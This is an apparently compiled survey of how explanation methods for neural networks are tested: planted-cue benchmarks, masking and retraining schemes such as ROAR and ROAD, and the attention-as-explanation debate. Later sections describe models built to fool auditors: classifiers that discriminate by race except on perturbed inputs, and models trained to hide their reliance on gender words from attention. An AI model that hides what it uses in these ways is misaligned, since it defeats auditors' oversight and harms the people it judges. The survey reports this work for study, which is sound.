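A planted cue shows which part of the input a model uses, but not what happens inside the network. Lindner and colleagues' 2023 compiler, Tracr, lets researchers plant the mechanism as well. A researcher writes a short program, and Tracr translates it into the weights of a transformer. The network learns nothing from data, so the researcher knows which components carry out each step. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of transformers, uses training instead. Its developers chose a circuit for each network and trained the network to follow it, which makes the weights more like those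 of an ordinary model.

Suppose a researcher builds the "either x1 or x2" program that reads x1 first. A method for finding circuits should return the components that read x1 and x2 and leave out any the program does not use. If the method also claims that one component reads x2 only when x1 is 0, the researcher can check this claim against the program.

These networks are unusually tidy, so a method might do well on a compiled program and fail on a network that spreads several jobs across the same components. InterpBench reduces this difference but does not remove it, because its networks also learned to follow a circuit that someone had chosen. Casper and colleagues list reverse-engineering models, citing Tracr, as one of several possible benchmarks, and they do not think any single benchmark is enough.

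### Whether the model learned the planted rule

Even a model with perfect accuracy may have learned a slightly different rule from the planted one. In the word-in-context test, every text in the synthetic test set contained the context marker and either #0 or #1, so a model that ignored the marker would also score 100%. A faithful explanation of that model might rank only one of the two words at the top, and its precision against the answer key would be 0.5.

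Bastings and colleagues discouraged this simpler rule by putting single markers into ordinary training examples. But the accuracy they report does not rule it out, and gradient length scored about 0.5 on the LSTM's two-word cues. Other methods found more of both markers on the same LSTM, but treating this as proof would mean judging one explanation by another. A tester could find out whether the model uses the simpler rule by removing the context marker from the test texts and checking whether #0 and #1 still determined the model's answer.

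In a known-answer test, the model may not use the planted cue as intended, but designers can usually rule this out with a better check. If they assign labels by coin flip, the model can't use the original content to predict them. Designers can also add or remove part of the cue to see whether the model uses that part.

### Simple cues and ordinary evidence

Planted cues are often much simpler than the evidence that models use in practice. Bastings and colleagues found that, for LSTMs, gradient × input had a precision of 1.00 on every single-word cue but only 0.35 on the word-in-context cue in long film reviews. Natural shortcuts can also involve several words. They cite work on film-review models that relied on phrases such as "3 out of 10", in which "3" alone would not indicate a bad review. Trojans may be similarly unrealistic, since Casper and colleagues acknowledge that models learn them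 unusually strongly and that real bugs may be harder to find.

Zhou and colleagues answer by comparing their tests to the unit tests that programmers run on small pieces of software. They recommend a dry run in which a developer, before analysing the real model, trains another that must use a known feature and checks whether the planned explanation method finds that feature. They also suggest using image and text generators to plant more realistic features. Failure in the dry run is a good reason to distrust a method, at least for similar cues, but a pass is a much weaker reason to trust it.

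A result may also hold only for inputs that contain the cue. The models that Bastings and colleagues trained also had to judge the sentiment of ordinary film reviews without markers, and a precision of 0.99 on marker words does not show that an explanation of those judgements would be faithful. The researchers would reply that they designed the test for debugging, where the aim is to find the shortcut. This is a fair defence, provided nobody reads the score as a measure of faithfulness in general.

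Sometimes a tester can know the right answer without planting it. In *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, Serrano (2024) points out that if a language model correctly names Pip as the main character of *Great Expectations*, it must have used at least part of the title. Similarly, in the sentence "The girl who babysits the children doesn't like when they misbehave", the word "girl" determines that the verb is "doesn't" rather than "don't".

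The choice of known-answer test can change which method looks best. For the LSTM on film-review sentences, integrated gradients did best on the word in context, but gradient × input did best on the ordered pair. Serrano varied whether the test sentences resembled a model's usual input. One set came from BLiMP, a collection of grammatical but often nonsensical sentences, and the other was generated by the models themselves. The score was the share of the preceding text a reader would have to check, starting with the highest-ranked word, before reaching one that determined the verb.

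| Model | Sentences | Gradient size (lower is better) | Gradient × input (lower is better) | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | BLiMP | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 | Self-written | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Mistral | BLiMP | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Mistral | Self-written | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| OLMo | BLiMP | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| OLMo | Self-written | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

Serrano would recommend gradient size for Llama 2 and Mistral, and neither method for OLMo, from either set. This agreement is some reassurance for testers who use artificial sentences, although it covers only one grammatical pattern. However, gradient × input looked useless for Llama 2 on BLiMP but nearly matched gradient size on the self-written sentences.

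### A feature that the model needs but the label does not depend on

A planted answer can be right about the data and wrong about the model. The blood-test example from the association requirement shows how. Let y be 1 for a patient with the disease and −1 for one without it. The machine's error x2 is 1 or −1 and has nothing to do with the disease. The reading is x1 = y + x2, and the model computes x1 − x2. There are four equally common cases:

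| Disease y | Machine error x2 | Reading x1 | Model's output x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Someone who knew only x2 would be right half the time, no better than guessing. Someone who knew only x1 would be right 75% of the time, because a reading of 0 is equally common in both groups. The model uses both features and is always right. Statisticians call a feature like x2, which helps only by correcting another feature, a suppressor variable.

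If a tester replaces x2 with its average of 0, the model outputs the reading and can no longer classify the two patients whose reading is 0. A removal test therefore counts x2 as important. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) say in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* that gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values do the same. They regard this as a failure of both the explanation methods and the removal tests.

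Their reason is that people misread such scores. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure depends on age. A good model may use age only to adjust the blood-pressure reading. An auditor who sees a high score for age might wrongly conclude that the model treats older people as more likely to be ill. Haufe and colleagues even question whether such a model "uses" age, because its output can be statistically independent of age. In the table, the output is 1 equally often for both values of x2.

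Their warning about misreading is sound, but it doesn't justify leaving x2 out. An explanation that described x2 as a correction to the reading would be faithful and harder to misread than a bare score.

Designers of a known-answer test have to decide whether the answer key lists the features associated with the label or the features the model uses. Bastings and colleagues list the features the model uses. Their context marker does not indicate either label by itself, but they include it because the model needs it to apply the rule.

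Zhou and colleagues argue that relying on a feature independent of the label can only reduce accuracy. That is true of their example, a white border added to images at random, but not of x2. It may not be true of all their planted cues either. If the cue brightens part of a photograph, a model could detect it by comparing that part with the untouched surroundings. The model would then need the surroundings even though they are independent of the label, so a faithful heatmap could score well below 100%. A watermark is probably less affected, since a network can recognise it without looking elsewhere. For the brightness cue, a tester could replace the surroundings with those of another photograph. If accuracy falls, the model uses the surroundings and the answer key wrongly leaves them out.

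## Whether removing input features tests the model or the removal

Testers usually check whether a model relies on a feature by removing that feature from the input. But if a model was trained only on complete reviews, a review with a fifth of its words blanked out is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. If the model's score falls, the cause may be the missing words or the unfamiliarity of what remains.

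Suppose a film-review classifier gives its chosen answer an average probability of 0.90. A tester masks the fifth of the words that an explanation ranks highest, replacing each with a blank symbol, and the average falls to 0.40. When she masks a random fifth instead, it falls to 0.55. Most words in a review say little about sentiment, so the blanks themselves probably cause much of the second fall. Even so, the 0.15 difference between the two results may not reliably measure the explanation's faithfulness.

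This comparison is valid only if both kinds of masking produce inputs equally unlike the model's training data and random masking removes almost no useful information. Targeted masking might remove every adjective and leave a string of small words, while random masking leaves some phrases whole. The table splits the same two falls, 0.50 and 0.35, in three ways, assuming that the effects of lost information and unfamiliar input add together.

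| | Targeted: lost information | Targeted: strangeness | Random: lost information | Random: strangeness | Explanation's real advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally strange | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Targeted masking stranger | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Random masking stranger | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

In the second row the explanation is no better than chance at finding informative words, and in the third it is much better than the difference of 0.15 suggests. The tester sees only the totals, which are the same in every row. The effects also may not be additive, since a model already confused by the blanks may make little use of the remaining words.

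### How large the distortion can be

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested an image classifier that was right on 76.68% of photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New models that they trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the photographs, but the original model could not use it because it had not been trained on such images.

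The same problem can occur with text models. Madsen and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a transformer, on each task in the ordinary way, then masked every word of the input. The model did worse than always guessing the most common class, although a model that treated the masks as missing information should do at least that well.

A strange input can also keep the score high when it should fall. Feng and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the least important word from an input, as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. People answered less accurately from the resulting fragments than from the full text, but the models kept their original answers. Such a fragment could get an excellent sufficiency score while revealing little about how the model handled the full text. The fragment might contain a shortcut that the model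 uses, but Feng and colleagues instead attribute the results to the models' overconfidence and sensitivity to small changes. They trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs.

For images, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, use the term "missingness bias" for the way a stand-in for missing pixels distorts predictions, and they found that it interferes with debugging. A model may process a black rectangle as if it were a tyre or a night sky. They recommend transformers, which can divide an image into patches, so that a tester can leave a patch out instead of painting over it. They describe this as less biasing, but some bias may remain because the model was trained on whole images, not incomplete sets of patches.

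Hase and colleagues (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that explanations should be based on altered inputs that still resemble the model's training data. They appeal to social alignment, Jacovi and Goldberg's idea about what people take an explanation to mean. Someone told that a word was important will assume that the model learned this from its data. But on an input unlike that data, the model's output may depend more on accidents of training, such as its random initial weights.

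### A model that behaves differently under test

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a developer could exploit this gap deliberately. The altered copies on which LIME and SHAP run the model often look artificial, such as a record of a 19-year-old with 30 earlier convictions. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that can discriminate by race against every real defendant but switch to a harmless feature whenever a record looks altered. The explanations from LIME and SHAP then mostly reflect the harmless behaviour.

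*SHLIME* (2025), which looks for a defence against an attack on LIME and SHAP, reprints earlier results on the COMPAS records of defendants. The results show how often LIME or SHAP ranked each feature in the top three, and the paper describes both methods as fooled.

A deletion test could fail in the same way, because changing any feature might trigger the harmless behaviour. Training a new model would not expose the trick either, since the new model would not contain it. Comparing real defendants whose records are alike except for race would be a better test.

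### Retraining on the altered data

Hooker and colleagues' answer to the problem of strange inputs was to make them familiar. Their test, called ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), has four steps:

1. Score every pixel in every training and test image with the explanation method.
2. Replace the top-scoring pixels, say 30% of each image, with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
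4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, then repeat with other percentages.

If the method found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall further than it does after random removal. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs, training five models for each setting. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that blocks negative signals on their way back through the network) did no better than a random ranking, though all three had seemed to work without retraining. Ordinary SmoothGrad also failed, but two variants did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance.

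These results are stronger evidence about the images than about the model. The retrained model did not produce the explanations, and its accuracy shows whether some model can still do the task without the missing pixels, not whether the original model relied on them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model has changed, but reply that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too.

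They also checked the method on artificial data with 16 features, where x is the list of features:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with label 1 if z > 0 and 0 otherwise

Here z is the signal, η is noise that all 16 features share, and ε is a little separate noise for each feature. The numbers in a and d are fixed, and a is zero for all but four features, so only those four contain the signal. The researchers fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve that have no signal. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the order had been a good one. With retraining, it did not fall until all twelve had been removed. Hooker and colleagues conclude that only ROAR, the method that retrains, revealed that the ranking was bad.

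However, the fitted model may have needed the twelve features. They contain the same noise η that contaminates the other four, so the model can use them to subtract it, as the blood-test model subtracted the machine's error. For example, let u = z + η, v = z − η and w = η, and suppose the model computes u − w, which equals z. If a tester sets w to 0, the model outputs z + η and makes mistakes, so it did depend on w. A model retrained without w can compute (u + v)/2, which also equals z, without losing accuracy. ROAR would therefore count w as unimportant because the task can be done without it, even though the first model depended on it.

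### Redundant features and Recursive ROAR

Retraining can also make a faithful explanation look useless. Suppose a model relies on the word "great" to classify "The movie is great. I really liked it.", and the explanation correctly identifies that word. After the tester masks "great" throughout the data and retrains, the new model learns to use "liked" and is just as accurate. Hooker and colleagues accept that unchanged accuracy is therefore ambiguous, though they expect accuracy to drop sharply once all the redundant features are removed.

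Madsen and colleagues designed Recursive ROAR to deal with this. The tester masks the top 10% of words, trains a new model, recalculates the importance scores on that model, and masks another 10%. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should mark "liked" as important, so the tester masks it next. Madsen and colleagues tried ordinary and Recursive ROAR on the 16-feature data, using the weights of a linear model as the explanation. Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as removing the four informative features first, while ordinary ROAR did worse. On a real set of long and repetitive hospital notes, gradient scores beat random masking only in the recursive version.

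To summarise a whole curve in one number, they use the relative area between curves, or RACU:

RACU = (area between the random curve and the explanation's curve) / (area between the random curve and the score with everything masked)

A value of 0 means that the explanation did no better than random masking. The verdicts varied between datasets and between models.

Recursion takes the test further from the original model, since by the fifth round the scores come from a model that has been through four rounds of masking and retraining. Madsen and colleagues say that the method evaluates an architecture, not a particular trained model. It can also miss some redundancy, because two words that duplicate each other may both be kept or both be removed in a single 10% step.

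### Gaps that give away the answer

Retrained models can also learn from which features are missing. Importance scores usually explain the correct label, so the pattern of masking depends on that label. If the method marks "bad" as evidence for a negative review, the tester masks "bad" in negative reviews. Any review that still contains the word is then probably positive, and the new model can learn to treat "bad" as a sign of a positive review. Madsen and colleagues saw accuracy rise slightly at 60% masking on one dataset, which they attribute to this kind of label leakage. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, an image paper from 2019, had already warned that the positions of missing pixels give the retrained model extra cues.

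Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much the locations of the removed pixels reveal about an image's class. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but showed it only which pixels the tester would remove, not their colours. With pixels selected by one version of integrated gradients, the classifier reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a model that saw the full photographs.

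They separate the sources of information as follows. I(A; B) is mutual information, or how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and a vertical bar means "for someone who already knows".

I(image; class) = I(image; class | mask) + I(mask; class) − I(mask; class | image)

"Image" here means the altured image with its gaps filled in. The left side limits how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure, and the second is the information leaked by the mask's shape. The last term is the information the mask would add for someone who had already seen the altered image. If the filler is a single flat colour, anyone can see the mask in the image, so the last term is zero and does not offset the leak.

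### Filling the gaps realistically

To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving a weight of 1/6 to each direct neighbour and 1/12 to each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. They then add a little noise so that a model cannot recognise the averages.

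They ranked eight attribution methods in two ways, by removing the most important pixels first and by removing the least important first. A good method should do well on both. The table gives the correlations between rankings, where 1 means identical.

| Rankings compared | Flat colour | Neighbour averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
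| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a flat colour, a SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients ranked last of four related methods if the tester removed the important pixels and first if the tester kept them. The leak explains this well, because a revealing mask raises accuracy in both cases, which counts against a method in the first and in its favour in the second.

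Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it made little difference once the filler was realistic. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), took 33 seconds for one method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

Consistent rankings can still be wrong, and a realistic filler puts back some of the information the tester removed. Adjacent pixels in these photographs have a correlation of 0.89, so averaging an isolated pixel's neighbours restores it almost exactly. Removing a solid block destroys far more information. The test therefore favours a heatmap that marks blobs over one that correctly marks scattered pixels.

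Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias of this sort in both ROAR and ROAD. They processed heatmaps in ways that used neither the model nor the data, so the processing could not add information about the model. The ROAR scores often improved anyway, and blurrier masks tended to score better on three image datasets. Processing may sometimes make the information in a noisy heatmap easier to use, but a better score does not show that the heatmap contains more of it. Their result also casts some doubt on the two winning methods in Hooker and colleagues' experiment, because those methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels.

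For text, a language model could fill the gaps with likely words. If the tester removes "terrible" from "The film was terrible and I walked out", the language model may well replace it with "awful". The classifier's score would then hardly change, even if it had relied entirely on "terrible".

### Keeping the important features instead

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) trace many poor ROAR results to negative attribution scores. An attribution method can give a feature a negative score because the feature counts against the predicted class. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so strongly negative features, which are often informative, stay in the image.

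Even a part of the object itself can get a negative score. Suppose a network starts with a probability of 0.5 for each of two classes, "kite" and "hawk", and one feature adds 1 to the raw score for "kite" and 2 to the one for "hawk". The network converts raw scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials, so the probability of "kite" becomes e/(e + e²), or about 0.27. The feature is evidence for a kite, but it lowers the probability of "kite". If the tester removes everything else, a retrained model can use this feature to recognise kites.

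Cai and colleagues suggest keeping the top-ranked features and removing the rest, so that higher accuracy indicates a better explanation. They also replace full retraining with brief fine-tuning from the original weights. In the fastest version, they adjust only the final layer. Most of the network stays fixed, so the result should depend more on the original model. They estimate that this version is 100 times faster than full retraining when it uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds.

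In their experiments, gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random removal under ROAR, as Hooker and colleagues reported for similar methods. Under the new tests, integrated gradients ranked first on all three small image datasets. One summary measure is the area between the accuracy curve for keeping the important features and the curve for removing them. By this measure, integrated gradients scored 21.50 on ImageNet for a conventional network but only 3.31 for a transformer, while a version that averages over noisy copies of the input scored about 30 on both.

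Cai and colleagues take the first of these results as support for their tests, because integrated gradients should do best in theory. But that judges a test by prior beliefs about the explanations. They also replaced the removed features with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses, which may have helped it, since Ju and colleagues found that methods score best when the test alters inputs the same way they do. Keeping the important features also reverses the effect of a leak. If the shape of the kept region reveals the class, accuracy rises, and so does the explanation's score. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping features, with full retraining, and found that it barely distinguished between the methods.

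### Fine-tuning with random masks

If the masks in training have nothing to do with any explanation, they cannot leak an explanation's view of the answer. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, therefore fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random gaps, and use that one copy to test every explanation method. Gaps in the test should be no larger than those in training, so the tester removes only some of the features in the explanation, chosen at random:

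number removed = the smaller of α·s and β·n

The tester removes αs or βn features, whichever is smaller, where s is the number of features in the explanation, n is the number in the whole input, α is the share of the explanation that the tester would like to remove, and β is the largest share of the input that was missing during fine-tuning. For an image of 1,000 patches with β = 0.1, the tester never removes more than 100. If the explanation has 400 patches and α = 0.5, the tester would like to remove 200 patches but removes only 100.

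To check the test, Zheng and colleagues took explanations from established methods and replaced a growing share of each with noise. A good test should rank versions with less noise higher. The table gives the correlation between that ideal ranking and the ranking from removing important features. Signs are reversed here so that 1 is best and −1 means the test ranked the noisiest version highest. R-Fidelity is an earlier test that removes a random part of the explanation without fine-tuning.

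| Data and starting explanation | Plain deletion | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 images, GradCAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet images, GradCAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film-review sentences, integrated gradients | 1.00 | not tested | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the GradCAM explanations almost exactly backwards. This is a serious failure if the heatmaps were good before noise was added, as the check assumes, but adding noise to an explanation that was already wrong need not make it worse. Even so, a test that can't rank a heatmap above pure noise is hard to trust.

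Limiting how much of an explanation is removed can give a complete explanation a score of zero. In the "either x1 or x2" model, with both features equal to 1, the complete explanation is {x1, x2}. If α is 0.5, the tester removes only one of the two, and the other keeps the output at 1. A larger α would let the tester remove both, but only if the model had been fine-tuned on inputs with that much missing. The score also applies to the fine-tuned copy, which may not use its inputs exactly as the original does.

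### Training the deployed model to accept masks

A developer can avoid testing a copy of the model by releasing a faithfulness measurable model, which is already trained to handle masked words. Madsen and colleagues leave half the texts in each small training batch unmasked. For each of the other texts, they pick a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of its words. Hase and colleagues had earlier trained models to handle a fixed number of masked words, but a deletion curve requires a model that can handle every masking rate.

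On 16 datasets, RoBERTa lost no accuracy on complete texts. However, it needed about twice as many rounds of training, and the larger version sometimes failed to learn two artificial tasks. With everything masked, it now did about as well as guessing the most common class.

Explanations choose specific words to mask, however, rather than random ones. There are 4,845 ways to mask four words in a 20-word review, so the model may rarely or never have seen the four that an explanation picks masked together. Madsen and colleagues therefore run a statistical test, called MaSF, on the masks from each explanation method. They record the network's internal activity on randomly masked validation texts, which gives a normal range for each value. For a text masked according to an explanation, they calculate a p-value for each of these values, which is the probability of one at least that extreme if the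 text were like the randomly masked ones. They combine the p-values within each text and then across the test set. A result below 0.05 counts as evidence that some of the masked texts are unfamiliar to the model.

After ordinary training, the test often flagged masked texts as unfamiliar, but after training with masks it rarely did. However, the test starts from the assumption that the texts are familiar and looks for evidence against it. Finding none does not prove that they are familiar, because the test may have missed a difference. For example, two internal values might each be high on many ordinary texts but never on the same one. A masked text that made both high would be new to the model, yet a test that checks each value separately could pass it. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that such a test can never confirm familiarity.

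Madsen and colleagues attribute a few results, however, to the test itself. On one artificial dataset, the test flagged fully masked texts even after the model was trained with masks. They argue that this happened because random masking seldom produces a fully masked text to compare with, and they note that the model's accuracy on such texts was normal. Their explanation is plausible, although accuracy can be normal for many reasons.

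On film-review sentences, gradient scores reached a RACU of 40%, compared with 26% in the same group's Recursive ROAR experiments. The models differ, so the difference in RACU does not show that training with masks made the explanations more faithful. Leave-one-out reached 171% when it distinguished words that supported the answer from words that opposed it. A value above 100% is possible because removing only the supporting words can push the model towards the opposite answer, which lowers its score more than removing every word does.

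Training with masks might also change what the tester is trying to measure. It rewards a model for using "liked" when "great" is missing, so the model may learn to depend less on any single word. It also doesn't protect against a dishonest developer, who could train a model to behave well whenever the input contains a mask.

### The case for leaving the model alone

Someone could object that none of these remedies is needed. A model gives an output for every possible input, so its response to a blanked-out review is as much a fact about it as its response to a complete one. Deployed models also receive damaged inputs, such as forms with empty fields and photographs partly blocked by a thumb. On this view, training the model to tolerate gaps changes the behaviour the tester set out to explain.

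Results for text give this view some support. On film reviews and yes-or-no questions, Zheng and colleagues found that plain deletion ranked the noisy explanations almost perfectly, and they recommend it for models that already handle missing features well. This is compatible with the poor results that Madsen and colleagues got from fully masked texts, since a test may rank several versions of one explanation correctly even when the model's inputs are unlike its training data. Zheng and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy under random masking before choosing a test. If random masking had lowered the film-review classifier's accuracy only from 0.90 to 0.88, the blanks alone would be unlikely to explain a fall to 0.40 under targeted masking, although targeted masking could still produce inputs less like the training data than random masking does.

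Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the explanation claims. "Masking these words lowers the score by 0.50" is true whatever caused the fall, and retraining the model would only make the claim harder to check. "The model based its answer on these words when it read the complete review" is about a different input, and the fall supports it only if the model treats masked and complete reviews in much the same way. Slack and colleagues' classifiers treat altered and real records differently. An explanation can correctly report that they behave harmlessly on altered records, but this does not show how they judge real defendants.

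## Whether changing the model's internals tests the same model

A tester can avoid strange inputs by changing something inside the network instead. The input stays complete and ordinary, but the change may put the network in an internal state that no input would produce. If the tester retrains the network or replaces its weights, the result may apply only to the new model.

### Different attention weights, same output

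In the models that Jain and Wallace studied, the attention weights α add up to 1, and the model uses them to combine the words' internal representations, or hidden states h, into a weighted sum:

α1·h1 + α2·h2 + … + αn·hn

A final layer turns the weighted sum of the hidden states into the output. Jain and Wallace compared attention with other rankings of the words. They also reasoned that if the heavily weighted words were responsible for the output, different weights should produce a different output. To test this, they changed only the weights and kept the hidden states fixed.

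"Attention Is Not Explanation" reports two experiments that changed a model's attention weights. The first shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. The second searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). The paper measures the difference between two sets of weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and at most about 0.69.

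In many cases, very different attention weights gave almost the same output. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the weights found by search highlighted "was", but both gave an output of 0.01. Shuffling the weights for this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the output, and that a heatmap of the original weights is therefore misleading. One exception was the hospital notes that the model linked to diabetes. A few words in these notes probably indicate the diagnosis strongly, and moving attention away from them did change the output.

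### Why the same output can be trivial

Changing the attention weights sometimes leaves the output the same because the hidden states being averaged are equal. Suppose a text has two words, both with hidden state h. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.9h + 0.1h = h, and so do any other weights that sum to 1. Nearly equal states are plausible in a BiLSTM because each word's state also carries information about its neighbours.

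Different attention weights can give the same output even when the hidden states differ. With two classes, the final layer in effect assigns one number to each hidden state and takes the average, weighted by attention. Suppose these numbers are 2, 0 and 1 for a three-word text. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give 1, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. Longer texts offer many more combinations. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) point out in *Attention is not not Explanation* that an average film review in one of the datasets has 179 words or word pieces, so a search can adjust 179 weights to match a single number.

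In the three-word example, the alternative weights would misdescribe the original calculation, which gave the third word no weight, so their existence doesn't discredit the original weights. But the original weights aren't a good explanation either, because the first two words have equal weights even though the first contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the second contributes nothing.

### Networks that produce the alternative weights themselves

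Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection is that attention weights come from a trained component that the rest of the network learned to work with. Jain and Wallace bypassed this component and chose new weights separately for each text, so they did not show that any network would produce those weights. They acknowledged that the attention component might be unlikely to produce the new weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention. They trained versions that gave every word the same weight and compared F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1). On hockey and baseball posts, F1 fell only from 0.942 to 0.934, so they left that dataset out of later experiments, along with a set of news articles. Altering attention weights on such a dataset would change little, whatever the weights meant. They also trained eight ordinary models from different random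 starting parameters. For notes of patients without diabetes, attention varied considerably between these models, which makes the differences that Jain and Wallace found there less striking.

They then trained a whole network, the adversary, to imitate the original model's outputs with different attention weights. Training minimised

(difference in outputs) − λ × (difference in attention weights)

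where a larger λ puts more emphasis on different attention. The table shows the results for λ = 0.001. For the last two columns, Wiegreffe and Pinter used each network's attention weights as fixed weights in a simpler model that processes every word separately, without context.

| Dataset | F1, original | F1, adversary | Difference in attention (at most 0.69) | F1, simpler model with original's weights | F1, simpler model with adversary's weights |
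|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital notes, diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.646 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Hospital notes, anaemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.576 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.623 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.615 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On full film reviews, the adversary did as well as the original with very different attention, so such alternatives don't arise only when weights are set by hand. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this, but they found that a single network usually could not move its attention as far as Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search did without changing its outputs more.

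The adversary's weights were much less useful to the simpler model than the ordinary attention weights on three of the four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about which words matter. On the diabetes notes, part of the gap may be due to the adversary's own loss of accuracy. The simpler model can benefit from a weight only if the word is informative by itself, so the result is evidence about the words and does not establish that the original BiLSTM relied on them.

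The training method also has limits. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that an adversary that has to repeat the original model's mistakes will tend to use the same patterns in the data, and so end up with similar attention. Failing to find different weights is therefore weak evidence that none exist. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method did not produce different attention for question answering or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

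### Models trained to hide what they use

A developer might want the attention weights to conceal something specific. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models with a penalty for attending to a list of forbidden words:

penalty = −λ × log(1 − total attention on forbidden words)

The penalty is zero if the forbidden words get no attention, and it grows without limit as they approach all of it. Pruthi and colleagues chose tasks in which the forbidden words were known to help. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data adjusted so that gender was a strong clue. In another, the pronouns in a biography determined the label. In a third, each film-review sentence came with an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, and the whole review sentence was forbidden. These are the results for BiLSTMs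 with λ = 0.1:

| Task | Accuracy without forbidden words | Ordinary model: accuracy | Ordinary model: attention on forbidden words | Penalised model: accuracy | Penalised model: attention on forbidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.4% | 0.08% |
| Gender of the person | 63.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | under 0.001% |
| Film review plus irrelevant sentence | 49.1% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 60.6% | 0.04% |

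On the first two tasks, the penalised models gave the gender words almost no attention but were as accurate as before, so they must still have been using those words. The BiLSTM lost accuracy on the third task, but a BERT model still classified about 91% of examples correctly while giving the review almost no attention.

To find out how the models did this, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on the pronouns to exactly zero. The BiLSTM still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time, because information about the pronouns had already spread to neighbouring words' states. In a model that doesn't pass information between words, accuracy fell to about 50%. That model's representations of the pronouns had become larger, which offset the low attention, just as a weight of 0.01 on a value of 100 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a value of 2.

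The deception also worked on people, although only three graduate students took part. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the penalised model's. They also rated how well each model's highlights captured the reasons for its predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. The penalised model scored 2.67, close to the ordinary model's 3.00. An adversary of the kind Wiegreffe and Pinter trained, which tended to put all its attention on one uninformative word, scored 1.00. Wiegreffe and Pinter had found that their adversaries' attention weights were poor guides for a simpler model, but Pruthi and colleagues showed that misleading weights can also look sensible.

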